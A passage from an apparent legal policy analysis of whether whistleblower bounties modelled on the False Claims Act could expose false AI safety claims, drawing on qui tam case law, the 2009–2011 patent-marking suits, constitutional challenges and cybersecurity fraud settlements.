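Even a generous percentage of a sanction may not make up for what some AI staff could lose by reporting. Beri and Baker illustrate the possible loss with Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. At a 30 percent share, the sanction would have to exceed $333 million to match one of those offers.

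Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small and contains only famous, successful cases. It leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who never reported. The 87 percent figure therefore applies only to people who spoke up, and those who stayed silent may have had equally strong moral motives.

### AI staff who spoke without a bounty

Some AI staff have criticised their employers with no prospect of a reward. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

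In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). The article also includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

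Even insiders with strong convictions may speak only when they can bear the loss. Both sets of case studies found moral motives, which could suggest that bounties are unnecessary, but they covered only people who spoke. The pharmaceutical relators said that most of their colleagues had been unwilling to risk their jobs, for personal or family reasons. The four signatories of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Coxon and Robinson made their criticisms as they left, although some critics may have left simply because they no longer wanted to work there.

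The laboratory results suggest that both readings are partly right, since some people reported at their own expense and a larger group reported only for a reward. Which group matters more depends on how many people know about a false claim. Suppose each person who knows decides independently, at the rates in Butler and colleagues' experiment. If six people know, a reward raises the chance that at least one reports from 67 percent to about 98 percent. If only two know, it raises that chance from 31 to 71 percent. All of these figures would be lower with real careers at stake, and colleagues often wait for each other to act. Still, a bounty is likely to add most where a developer has let only a few people know the truth.

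A bounty could also bring out a different kind of information, because a relator must identify a false statement that a court could test. Robinson's remark about OpenAI's culture may be correct, but it does not identify such a statement.

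## What court records show about weak, copied and mass-produced suits

A relator needs no one's approval to file a complaint with the court and send it to the Justice Department, so critics expect bounties to attract bad lawsuits as well as good ones.

A frivolous suit has no reasonable basis in fact or law, such as one accusing a developer of inventing its test scores merely because they look too good. A weak suit has some evidence, but probably not enough to win. A parasitic suit may be correct, but the relator took the facts from the government or the newspapers and added nothing to them.

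A court can throw out a frivolous suit early and make the relator pay the defendant's costs. It can't do this with a weak suit, because someone has to investigate before anyone knows how weak it is. A parasitic suit is objectionable even when the evidence is strong, because it would reward a relator who contributed none of that evidence.

### Suits copied from public records

Informers have abused rewards for centuries. In Tudor England they revived forgotten statutes and threatened to sue unless their targets paid them off, according to the Congressional Research Service. Informers became so unpopular that Elizabeth I issued a proclamation in 1566 to protect them from mobs. Offenders also abused the system by getting friends to sue them first, which blocked everyone else's suit.

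The best-known American example is *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. Electrical contractors in the Pittsburgh area had colluded on bids for public works projects. Their contracts were with local governments, but a substantial part of their pay came from the United States. Prosecutors had already indicted the contractors when Marcus sued, and the government complained that he had copied the indictment. He won a judgment of $315,100.91 and was entitled to half.

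An appeals court reversed the judgment, but the Supreme Court restored it because the Act did not then require a relator to supply new information. The Court also noted that the government's half of the recovery was about three times the criminal fines. So even a copied suit can recover money that prosecutors left uncollected, though the government could have sued for it without paying Marcus.

In a companion case over a hospital, *U.S. ex rel. Ostrager v. Contractors*, the alleged loss was only $7,620. The relator sought $49,240, which was double the alleged loss plus $2,000 from each of 17 defendants. Prosecutors had already indicted those defendants too.

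Attorney General Francis Biddle asked Congress in August 1942 to abolish these suits. The Senate passed a repeal bill that year and the House passed one in 1943, but by then opposition had grown in the Senate. Congress compromised in 1943 by banning suits based on information the government already had.

That rule also stopped relators who had done nothing wrong. In 1984 a federal appeals court dismissed a Medicaid fraud suit by the state of Wisconsin because the state had already reported the fraud to federal officials, which the law required it to do. Two years later Congress replaced the rule with the public disclosure bar, which depends on what the public knows rather than what the government knows.

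### The rules against copying today

The current U.S. Code applies the bar to disclosures in federal hearings in which the government is a party, in federal reports, audits or investigations, and in the news media. A relator can still sue as an original source if he gave the government the information before it became public, or if he has independent knowledge that materially adds to the public information and gives that knowledge to the government before suing. A relator like Marcus would now lose unless he met one of those tests or the government opposed dismissal.

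Before the 2010 amendment, a stricter version of the bar required an original source to have "direct and independent knowledge" and denied courts jurisdiction over barred suits (U.S. Code, 2010). Now a suit based on public information can go ahead if the Justice Department opposes its dismissal. But if the government takes over a case that rests mainly on others' public disclosures, the relator's share cannot exceed 10 percent. In the case of the forty invoices, the engineer would then receive at most $1.3 million instead of up to $3.3 million.

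The first-to-file rule blocks a second relator's suit on the same facts while the first is pending, which prevents several people from claiming shares for the same tip. A defendant could exploit the rule by having a friend sue first, as defendants did in Tudor England, but the friend could not drop the case without official consent.

Courts have also refused to pay relators for frauds they did not expose. Gibson Dunn describes a veteran who accused a military contractor of several frauds. The government joined his suit but settled different claims for more than $13 million, so he received no share. In 2026 an appeals court ruled that he could not recover his legal fees either. An engineer who reported a faked refusal rate would run the same risk if investigators found a billing fraud and the government settled only that claim.

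### How often relators sue without a good case

*Evidence from the False Claims Act* (Kwok, 2013) found little evidence of "filing mills", law firms that file many weak suits in the hope that a few will pay. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) studied several thousand unsealed suits and found that firms with more experience of qui tam work tended to do better than newcomers. If those firms had relied on volume, they should have done worse. Relators' lawyers usually earn nothing when they lose, so careless filing wastes their time.

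In *Qui Tam Provisions and the Public Interest*, Broderick (2007) found that more than 90 percent of the cases the government declined to join ended without any recovery, which is close to the failure rate that Casey and Niblett cite for 2009. Suits like these cost defendants money without any return to the public.

Not all declined suits are frivolous. The Justice Department may decline a suit because the loss is small, the evidence would take years to collect or its lawyers are busy. Declining also makes a suit more likely to fail, because the relator must continue without federal lawyers and investigators. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) examined the department's screening, which is hard to judge from success rates because the decision to decline itself affects them.

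Some suits that the government declines to join still succeed. In March 2026, relators in South Carolina won a $15 million verdict, before any tripling, against a contractor that had provided support services at military bases in Afghanistan and had avoided paying the government for lost property. The jury rejected some of the relators' other accusations, according to Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026), but the relators still asked the court to make the contractor pay more than $96 million in legal fees and costs, over six times the verdict. The update's speakers, who defend companies, doubt that the court will grant the request in full.

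The Justice Department counted more than $5.3 billion in recoveries from qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year, but the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) warns that the department's totals include large judgments still on appeal, from which the government has collected nothing. One of them, a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen in a declined suit, makes up about 30 percent of the qui tam figure. A single case can therefore determine whether declined suits look valuable in a given year.

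### Data miners and the rise in filings

Relators filed 980 qui tam suits in the 2024 fiscal year, 1,297 in 2025 and more than 780 in the first half of 2026. Data miners, the relators who search public data for signs of fraud, filed over 45 percent of these suits, or roughly 1,400. Other relators filed about 1,700, or fewer than 700 a year, so the record totals are poor evidence that bounties have produced a flood of complaints from employees.

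Pandemic loans have been a popular target because outsiders could compare borrowers' names with public information about their size and ownership, without needing inside information. In March 2026, the government joined a suit filed by a company called Verity Investigations. The government alleges that a fashion retailer obtained a $2 million loan meant for businesses with no more than 300 employees, when the retailer and its affiliates had 366.

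Data miners vary greatly in skill. Abe Souza, a former federal prosecutor who took part in Husch Blackwell's discussion, worked with some who were "incredibly sophisticated" and others whose crude methods helped little. An unusual figure may have an innocent explanation, and a public database seldom shows what a company's managers knew.

The Justice Department says that suits by data miners succeed less often than cases it starts itself, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ announces FCA initiative for data miners* (2026). That comparison is not very informative, because the department ought to do better when it can see confidential records and choose its own cases. Comparing data miners with insiders would better show whether public data can replace a witness.

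AI has made complaints easier to write. Scott Marrah, a defence lawyer at Reed Smith, said in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) that allegations that would once have taken a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. He also described recent investigations in which clients received subpoenas because of AI analysis that lacked context. In one, the government itself had misread the data, and the investigation appears to have ended after the client explained the figures.

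Cheaper suits weaken the natural deterrent that Casey and Niblett describe. The relator in their example has a 10 percent chance of success. If AI cuts that relator's possible loss from $500,000 to $50,000, the reward needed to justify suing falls from $4.5 million to $450,000. The defendant's costs may not fall as much, because its lawyers still have to find records, interview staff and answer every allegation.

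### How the government filters suits

Courts first screen these suits by requiring a relator to plead fraud "with particularity", which normally means stating what was false, who said it, when and how. The Justice Department also advises data miners to consider other explanations for their findings and to show how the evidence points to both falsity and scienter, the required state of mind. A relator whose only evidence is an unusual number may not get past the pleading stage.

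The department can also ask a court to dismiss a suit over the relator's objection. The Supreme Court strengthened this power in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Polansky, a doctor, had accused a company of helping hospitals overbill Medicare. The government declined the case, but years later decided the burden of producing documents outweighed the likely benefit. The Court held that the government may intervene late to seek dismissal, and that judges should grant a reasonable request in all but exceptional cases.

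The department has used this power sparingly. Officials said in 2020 that it had moved to dismiss about 50 suits since the start of 2018, roughly as many as in the previous thirty years. Relators were filing more than 600 suits a year, so even at the higher rate the department moved to dismiss only a few percent of them. Most weak suits end because the relator drops them or a judge rules against them.

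In April 2026 the Justice Department announced FOCUS (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics). Its announcement, *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, invites data miners to meet department lawyers and explain why their signals reliably indicate fraud. The department will give priority to those who investigate carefully before suing and understand the rules of the relevant programme. The meetings are voluntary, so FOCUS cannot stop a careless data miner from filing. LexBlog's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Addresses Rising Number of FCA Qui Tam Cases* (2026) nevertheless identifies possible new ways to get suits dismissed early.

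Data miners have good reason to attend, because their suits often depend on the government's willingness to join or to oppose dismissal under the public disclosure bar. But Gibson Dunn points out that FOCUS does not address the outside investors who increasingly fund these suits. A relator with an investor's money can afford to continue after the government declines to join. Douglas Baruch, a defence lawyer quoted by Bantz, fears that well-funded relators will do so, at a cost some companies cannot afford.

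A second policy, issued in May, directed government lawyers to review new suits over state-run, federally funded benefit programmes within 60 days if possible and 120 at most (Shumate, 2026, *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters*). They must then let the relator proceed alone, investigate further, or seek dismissal because the allegations are too vague or legally deficient.

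The memorandum's criteria for letting a relator proceed alone include supporting evidence, a familiar type of fraud, potential damages below $10 million and aggravating factors such as concealment. Under this policy, the department may decline a suit and leave it to the relator because it looks sound and simple. Defendants and researchers would therefore be wrong to treat every declined suit as a failed one.

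Faster screening requires enough lawyers, and Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Brain Drain Hampers Push to Speed Benefits Fraud Lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff departures threaten to undercut the Justice Department's plan to speed up these lawsuits. The plan would not normally cover a suit over an AI model sold to a federal agency, so an engineer who filed one could still wait years for a decision.

### An official veto and a cap on rewards

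West Virginia legislators have considered a much stricter filter. *House Bill 4811* (Funkhouser, 2026) would extend the state's law on false Medicaid claims to other state spending. The state's attorney general would have to decide whether each suit had a "reasonable basis in fact". If the attorney general found that it didn't, a suit not involving Medicaid would end, although the relator could appeal. The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026.

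This would remove frivolous suits early, but the official would have to judge untested evidence. An engineer might know that a manager changed a refusal rate but not have a copy of the original log. A court could order the developer to produce the log, but an official doing a quick review might find no reasonable basis for the case and stop it first. A veto also gives a relator little protection from an attorney general who doesn't want to confront a large AI company.

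The bill would also cap a relator's reward at 20 percent or $250,000, whichever was lower, in cases outside Medicaid that the state joined. If the state declined to join, the cap would be $1 million unless a court found a larger award necessary. Caps like these discourage people from suing on the basis of rumours, but $250,000 is only about 15 percent of Kokotajlo's $1.7 million in equity. The caps would deter the engineer with the log more than a data miner who has no job to lose.

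Outside Medicaid, the bill would require actual knowledge of the falsehood and allow a defence of innocent mistake. A manager who deliberately avoided looking at the test results might therefore escape liability, although the federal Act covers deliberate ignorance. The change would protect some careless companies from weak suits, but it would also excuse some dishonest companies.

### Suits over published system cards

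An outsider with AI tools could already search every published system card for contradictions. The software might find that a developer reported a 98 percent refusal rate in one document and 91 percent in another, or promised a test that never appeared. It could then match the developer's name to a list of federal contracts and draft a complaint the same day.

Most such complaints would be weak for reasons unrelated to the public disclosure bar. The two rates may come from different versions of the model or different sets of questions. The relator would still have to connect the false figure to a claim for federal money and show that someone acted knowingly. Frontier developers also publish far fewer documents than hospitals submit bills, so a data miner has too few records to search for outliers. Mass-produced suits are more likely to target the many contractors that build products on these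 models and advertise them to agencies.

Many courts treat a fraud as publicly disclosed once both the false statement and the facts that contradict it are public. Where they were published also matters, and courts have disagreed about whether a company's own website counts as "news media". A newspaper article comparing the two refusal rates would count as public disclosure, as would a federal audit. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that an agency's written reply to a freedom of information request is a federal report, so an outsider can't avoid the public disclosure bar by asking an agency for the same documents.

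These invented cases assume that the false figure helped the developer obtain federal money.

| Who sues, and with what evidence | Likely result under the rules against copying |
|---|---|
| An outsider repeats a newspaper's report that two system cards conflict | The court dismisses the suit unless the government objects |
| An outsider's software finds a conflict that nobody has reported | Uncertain, because courts disagree about company websites |
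| An independent tester reruns the test, gets 80 percent instead of 98, and sues before anyone publishes the result | The suit probably goes ahead, because the contradicting result is not public |
| An engineer has an unpublished log showing that a manager changed the figure | The suit goes ahead |
| The engineer sues after a newspaper has questioned the figure | The suit goes ahead if the log materially adds to the article and the engineer gave it to the government first |
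| A second engineer sues over the same changed figure while the first suit is pending | The court dismisses the second suit |

Unlike a data miner studying hospital bills, who cannot examine the patients, an independent tester with access to an AI model can ask it the same questions the developer did and produce new evidence. This makes some outsiders' suits more valuable than those based on documents alone. However, the tester may make an honest mistake, because the public model may have different safeguards from the version the developer tested.

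A tester who wants to keep the right to sue should give the results to the government before publishing them. Otherwise news coverage could make the finding public, and the tester would have to show independent knowledge that materially adds to the coverage. This is awkward for researchers who normally publish quickly so that others can check their work.

State investigations can also lead to public disclosures that block copied suits. News coverage of California's complaint against OpenAI over its assurances about monitoring and testing is a public disclosure, even though the complaint itself is not a federal hearing or report. An outsider who copied the allegations into a False Claims Act suit would probably lose. An OpenAI employee with unpublished records could still sue if the same assurances had helped the company obtain federal money.

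The first-to-file rule could do more damage than the public disclosure bar. Suppose a data miner files a vague suit over a developer's refusal rates, and the engineer with the log files a month later, unaware of the first complaint because it is under seal. Courts disagree about whether a complaint too vague to survive can still block a later, better one. If it can, the engineer may lose the reward to someone who never saw the log. The government could still use the evidence, but an engineer who foresaw this might decide not to come forward. Legislators designing a bounty for AI safety claims could avoid the problem by letting a later relator with materially better evidence replace the first or share the award.

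## The patent-marking suits of 2009 to 2011 and the constitutional limits on private enforcement

From 1842, US federal law let anyone sue a company that falsely labelled a product as patented in order to deceive the public. The person who sued could keep half the fine as a bounty, even if the government had lost no money. A patent number on a product warns competitors not to copy it, so a false number can discourage lawful competition. Few people sued until a court ruling in December 2009 greatly increased the possible fines. *The False Marking Gold Rush* (Clopton, 2024) reports that 953 suits were then filed in less than two years, compared with 44 in the previous seven years. Congress responded by abolishing the bounty.

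### How one ruling started the wave

In 1952 Congress set the fine at no more than $500 "for every such offense", partly because informers under the older $100 penalty rarely received more than $50. Most courts treated all copies of a falsely marked product as one continuous offence. A successful relator could therefore expect at most $250, far less than a patent lawsuit costs.

In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool*, Forest Group accused Bon Tool of infringing its patent on stilts for construction workers. Bon Tool replied that Forest Group's own stilts lacked a part the patent required, so the patent number on them was false. The trial judge agreed and fined Forest Group $500. Bon Tool appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, and the court ruled that every falsely marked article was a separate offence.

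*False Patent Marking* (Yeh, 2011) explains that the court relied on the statute's wording, which forbids marking "any unpatented article". It also relied on the bounty, because Congress could hardly have expected people to pay for patent litigation to split $500 with the government. The court added that judges could set the fine at a fraction of a penny for cheap goods. When the case returned to the trial judge, Forest Group had to pay $180 for each of 38 stilts, or $6,840 in all.

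The fine in the case that started the wave was modest, but the theoretical maximum in other cases was much higher. A patent attorney named Pequignot had sued Solo Cup over about 21.8 billion plastic lids marked with expired patents. At the maximum of $500 per lid, the fine would have been almost $11 trillion.

The timing suggests that money caused the wave of suits. In March 2008, a trial court had already ruled in the Solo Cup case that an expired patent number could count as false marking. Docket Report (2010) found only 13 new suits of that kind in the next twenty months. Lawyers had a legal theory and plenty of targets, but few sued until the fine applied to each article.

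### Who sued, and for how much

Twenty-four law firms filed ten or more suits each after the ruling, and only one of them had filed a false-marking case before. Lawyers told Clopton they had searched shop shelves for expired patent numbers. One firm paid its staff bonuses for finding them and recruited high-school students to help. Some plaintiffs were companies created to file these suits. Kilts Resources registered in Texas on 15 November 2010, filed its first suit four days later and eventually filed thirty.

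Most of the suits concerned expired patents, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Wave of False Marking Lawsuits*. The labels had once been accurate, and some companies had a fairly innocent reason for keeping them. Solo's moulds lasted 15 to 20 years, and the company followed its lawyers' advice to remove the expired patent numbers only as the moulds wore out. In June 2010 the Federal Circuit held that a product with an expired patent was "unpatented", but that Solo was not liable because it had wanted to save money and avoid disruption, not to deceive anyone.

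Most defendants settled before a court examined their motives. Farella Braun + Martel's *Exposure And Settlement Value In False Marking Claims* analysed Justice Department records of 57 settlements from May to November 2010. The settlements ranged from $2,500 to $350,000 and averaged $59,763. Foley's *Gray Quoted on False Marking Settlements* (2011) reported that only 13 percent of settlements exceeded $100,000. Paying $60,000 was cheap for a company facing a theoretical fine of billions. At the time of Farella Braun + Martel's analysis, no relator who wasn't a competitor of the defendant had won a reported judgment.

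The relator's half of an average settlement was about $30,000. That was enough to attract people who could find a violation on a shampoo bottle, but it would not tempt an AI engineer with $1.7 million in equity to lose. A small bounty for violations that are easy to find therefore tends to attract outsiders, even if lawmakers meant it for insiders.

### How Congress ended the suits

In March 2010, less than three months after the ruling, Representative Darrell Issa introduced a bill to stop the suits. Congress eventually acted through the America Invents Act, a much larger patent law that President Obama signed in September 2011. Since then, only the government has been able to sue for the fine. A competitor can sue for compensation if the false label has harmed its business. Marking a product with an expired patent that once covered it is no longer a violation.

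The change applied to pending cases, so more than 200 suits ended at once. Plaintiffs filed only four more in the rest of 2011 and nine in 2012. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had complained of "frivolous and vexatious litigation", so lawmakers who support whistleblowers may not support every bounty.

Congress could have kept the bounty and added government screening or a lower cap on fines. The courts had already begun to make weak suits harder to bring. In March 2011, the Federal Circuit ruled that a complaint must give specific evidence of intent to deceive (Sunstein, *False Marking Cases Might Soon Be Extinct*). Crudo (2012) objects that the new law ignores the harm false marking does to the public, because only direct competitors can now recover anything. Clopton counts suits and payments, so his data can't show whether the suits made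 patent labels more accurate, but even if they did, the bounty was too unpopular to survive.

### Which of these problems an AI bounty would share

Private plaintiffs in patent-marking cases did not have to notify the government before suing. Several could sue over the same product, and Farella Braun + Martel found no sign that officials checked whether settlements were adequate. A bounty for false AI safety claims could avoid these problems by copying three parts of the False Claims Act: the requirement that complaints be filed under seal, the first-to-file rule, and the Justice Department's power to seek dismissal.

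Anyone with a patent number could look up whether the patent had expired. Some AI safety claims are just as easy to check. For example, anyone can read a developer's system cards and see that a risk tier it promised to publish is missing. An altered refusal rate is much harder for outsiders to spot. Legislators who want to hear from insiders could limit the reward to people with non-public evidence, which would also cover independent testers with new results.

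The hardest problem is setting the size of the fine. The False Claims Act starts from the government's loss, but a false system card may cost the government nothing, so lawmakers would need another basis. California's SB 53 has a weakness like the patent-marking law's, since its $1 million cap applies to each violation. If a developer published a false refusal rate in a system card and repeated it on 40 web pages, the maximum fine might be $1 million or $41 million, depending on how a court counted violations. If California added a bounty without settling how to count them, a single ruling could multiply the reward, as *Forest Group* did. A cap on the total fine for each underlying falsehood would prevent this.

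| Feature | Patent-marking suits | False Claims Act suit over an AI contract | Bounty on published AI safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government screening | None before filing | Investigation under seal and power to seek dismissal | Depends on the statute |
| Who can find a violation | Any shopper | Mostly insiders | Anyone for missing or conflicting statements; mostly insiders for altered results |
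| Basis of the penalty | Up to $500 per article, whatever the harm | Triple the loss, plus a penalty per claim | No obvious government loss to measure |
| Statements that were once true | Violations until 2011, if meant to deceive | Relevant only if material to a claim | Old system cards, unless the statute exempts them |

Outdated system cards could prompt lawsuits much as expired patent numbers on products did. A developer might accurately report in a system card that a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, then update the model and leave the card online. If the new version refuses only 91 percent, the card could mislead readers, but the developer may have been careless rather than dishonest. A statute could require a date and model version on every figure and base liability on whether the figure was accurate on that date.

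A good-faith defence would not be enough to prevent abusive suits, because it helps only defendants who can afford to litigate until a judge considers it. Patent law required plaintiffs to prove a purpose to deceive, a harder test than SB 53's, and companies still paid to settle.

### Whether an uninjured person can sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual injury that the court can remedy. Relators usually have no such injury. The chance of winning a bounty doesn't give them standing, because it exists only as a result of the lawsuit.

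The Supreme Court solved this problem for the False Claims Act in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). It held that the Act assigns part of the government's claim to the relator, who can therefore rely on the government's injury. Similarly, a debt collector who buys an unpaid debt can sue the borrower, even though the borrower owed the money to someone else. The Court also relied on the long history of qui tam suits.

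In the case of the forty invoices, the government's injury is the money it lost. The injury is harder to identify when a false system card affects no federal payment. In the closest precedent, a patent attorney named Stauffer sued Brooks Brothers after buying bow ties marked with patents that had expired more than 50 years earlier. A trial judge dismissed his suit for lack of standing, but the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in August 2010. It held that any violation of the marking statute injures the United States and that the statute assigns the government's claim to the relator.

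On that reasoning, Congress could ban false AI safety claims and let relators sue over them even if nobody in government had relied on the claims. But one specialised appeals court decided *Stauffer*, and other appeals courts would not have to follow it in an AI case. In *Stevens* the government alleged a loss of money as well as a breach of its laws, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the breach alone was enough. A bounty tied to federal contracts avoids this doubt.

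### Whether relators take the President's power

Other objections come from Article II of the Constitution. Its Vesting Clause gives executive power to the President, its Take Care Clause requires the President to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, and its Appointments Clause governs the appointment of federal officers. Critics argue that suing on the government's behalf is an executive power, which Congress can't give to private plaintiffs whom the President neither chose nor controls.

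In the 2023 *Polansky* case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that there were "substantial arguments" for this view. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the issue in an appropriate case, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports.

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. The government declined to join her suit, and after several years of litigation the defendants challenged the constitutionality of the qui tam provisions. In 2024 a federal trial judge ruled that relators are officers of the United States. The judge reasoned that they exercise significant authority and hold an "office of relator" that exists even when nobody fills it, and dismissed the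 case because the President had not appointed Zafirov.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that relators are not officers because they hold no continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, pays a single share of any recovery, and cannot pass to anyone else if the relator abandons the suit. Branch compared relators to a merchant the government had hired to appraise particular imports. The Supreme Court held in 1890 that the merchant was not an officer.

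This reasoning would probably protect an AI bounty too, as long as it paid relators case by case. But the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the Take Care and Vesting arguments back to the trial court. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) observes that the judges repeatedly discussed control at the hearing, but it played almost no part in their decision.

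The government's control over private suits is likely to matter more in future constitutional challenges. The False Claims Act gives the government a good deal of control, while the patent-marking statute gave it almost none. In 2011, a federal judge in Ohio struck down the patent-marking statute under the Take Care Clause, then changed his mind after the government intervened to defend it. Most other judges who considered the objection rejected it. Clopton suggests that the statute's long history may help defenders of qui tam suits, because it allowed private enforcement from 1842 without government supervision or any loss of government money.

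A Fifth Circuit decision of 13 November 2026 shows how strong the government's control can be. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported breaches of the trial rules to her supervisors and then to the US drug regulator, and Ventavia fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government would not have authorised and bought the vaccine without it.

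The government first declined the case but later sought to end it, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, writing that the claims "remain the Government's to control". The court also upheld the dismissal of Jackson's separate retaliation claim.

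The same could happen to an engineer who accuses an AI developer of faking test results if the administration considers the model important to national policy. Strong government control over qui tam suits makes them easier to defend under the Constitution, but it also makes relators more dependent on officials who may not want the case to proceed.

### The Janssen verdict and other pending challenges

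The largest sum at stake is the $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company. Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio sued in 2012, alleging that its marketing of drugs for unapproved uses had led federal health programmes to pay improper claims. Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions* divides the judgment into $360 million in damages, triple the government's $120 million loss, and more than $1.2 billion in penalties, over ten times that loss. Even under a law that bases damages on actual losses, a penalty for each claim can far exceed the harm, as a fine for each patent label can.

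Janssen told the Third Circuit that the qui tam provisions violate all three clauses of Article II. The Justice Department defends the provisions in general, but it told the court in August 2025 that the trial judge had made several legal errors, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*. The court heard the case in March 2026 and then sent it to a mediator. A settlement would leave the constitutional question open in the Third Circuit. Nadia Patel, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*, had expected the court to decide the appeal on other grounds.

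The full Fifth Circuit upheld the qui tam provisions in 2001. Two of its current judges, Stuart Kyle Duncan and James Ho, have since questioned that result, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) identifies a pending appeal, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, that raises the issue again. The Seventh Circuit refused to take up the question in November 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co*. The Sixth Circuit declined to revisit its own precedent in January 2026.

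Every federal appeals court that has ruled on these challenges has rejected them, so relators can sue for now. But three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the challenges, which makes it risky to build a federal AI bounty entirely on private suits. If the Court struck down the qui tam provisions, the government could still sue under the False Claims Act, and Congress could still pay informants through an agency-run reward programme, where they never represent the United States in court.

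### How far a state law would escape these objections

A state could avoid most of the federal problems by creating its own bounty and letting relators sue in state court. The federal standing rule limits only federal courts, and Article II concerns the President's powers, not a governor's or state attorney general's. California lets workers sue employers for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf under its Private Attorneys General Act. *The New Qui Tam*, a law review article, proposes extending this model to consumer protection and other state laws, with relators taking on the state's interest in enforcing them.

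SB 53 would be a natural place to try this, but the legislature would have to amend it to let relators sue. State constitutions also separate powers, so a defendant could make a version of the Article II argument under state law. A California appeals court rejected one such challenge to the Private Attorneys General Act in 2022, though courts elsewhere might disagree.

A developer might try to move the case to federal court, but if the relator lacked standing there, the court would normally have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. The federal ban on excessive fines still applies to the states, so a $1 million penalty for every web page that repeated the same false figure could be struck down. Congress could also override the state law with a federal AI law, and it could end suits that relators have already filed, as it did with the patent-marking suits.

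## What the cybersecurity settlements show

Companies that sell to the US government often have to vouch for their own cybersecurity, and relators have accused some of them of exaggerating it. These cases are the closest existing parallel to lawsuits over false AI safety claims. In both fields, a company describes technical safeguards that its customers can't easily inspect, while its own specialists know whether the description is accurate.

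Most of the cases concern the Defense Department. Since 2017 its contracts have required companies that handle sensitive defence information to follow a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, which lists security controls such as running antivirus software. Contractors assess themselves against the standard and report a score between −203 and 110, losing more points for missing more important controls. The department planned to require outside assessments for many contracts only from November 2026, according to HaystackID's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*.

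In October 2021 the Justice Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. It targets those who knowingly sell deficient security products, misrepresent their security practices or fail to report breaches, according to the department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*. The department had settled 15 such cases by March 2026, Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports. Nine of those settlements came in fiscal year 2025 and brought in more than $52 million. That was triple the previous year's total, according to Covington (2026), but less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion from all False Claims Act cases.

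A company can face one of these cases even if nobody broke into its systems. Brenna Jenny, the department's senior official for False Claims Act cases, said in January 2026 that they are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations". A bounty for reporting false AI safety claims would need to work the same way, because its purpose would be to correct a claim before anyone was harmed.

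### Who started the cases and what they earned

The table lists 12 of the 18 or more settlements since the initiative began.

| Defendant and date | Amount | Alleged failure or false statement | Who started the case | Relator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules | Former employee | $2.6 million |
| Penn State, October 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls on 15 contracts | Chief information officer of a research lab | $250,000 |
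| Health Net, February 2025 | $11.2 million | Certified compliance but did not scan for known weaknesses | The government | None |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 when a consultant found −142 | Head of security | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant system for 29 contracts | Former director of engineering | Over $1.5 million |
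| Aero Turbine, July 2025 | $1.75 million | Lacked required controls and shared protected files with a company in Egypt | The company reported itself | None |
| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8 million | Said that vulnerable software met security standards | Former director | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a score for a computer system that did not exist | Two former cybersecurity staff | $201,250 |
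| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | $421,234 | Failed to protect drawings of defence parts | Former quality control manager | Unclear |
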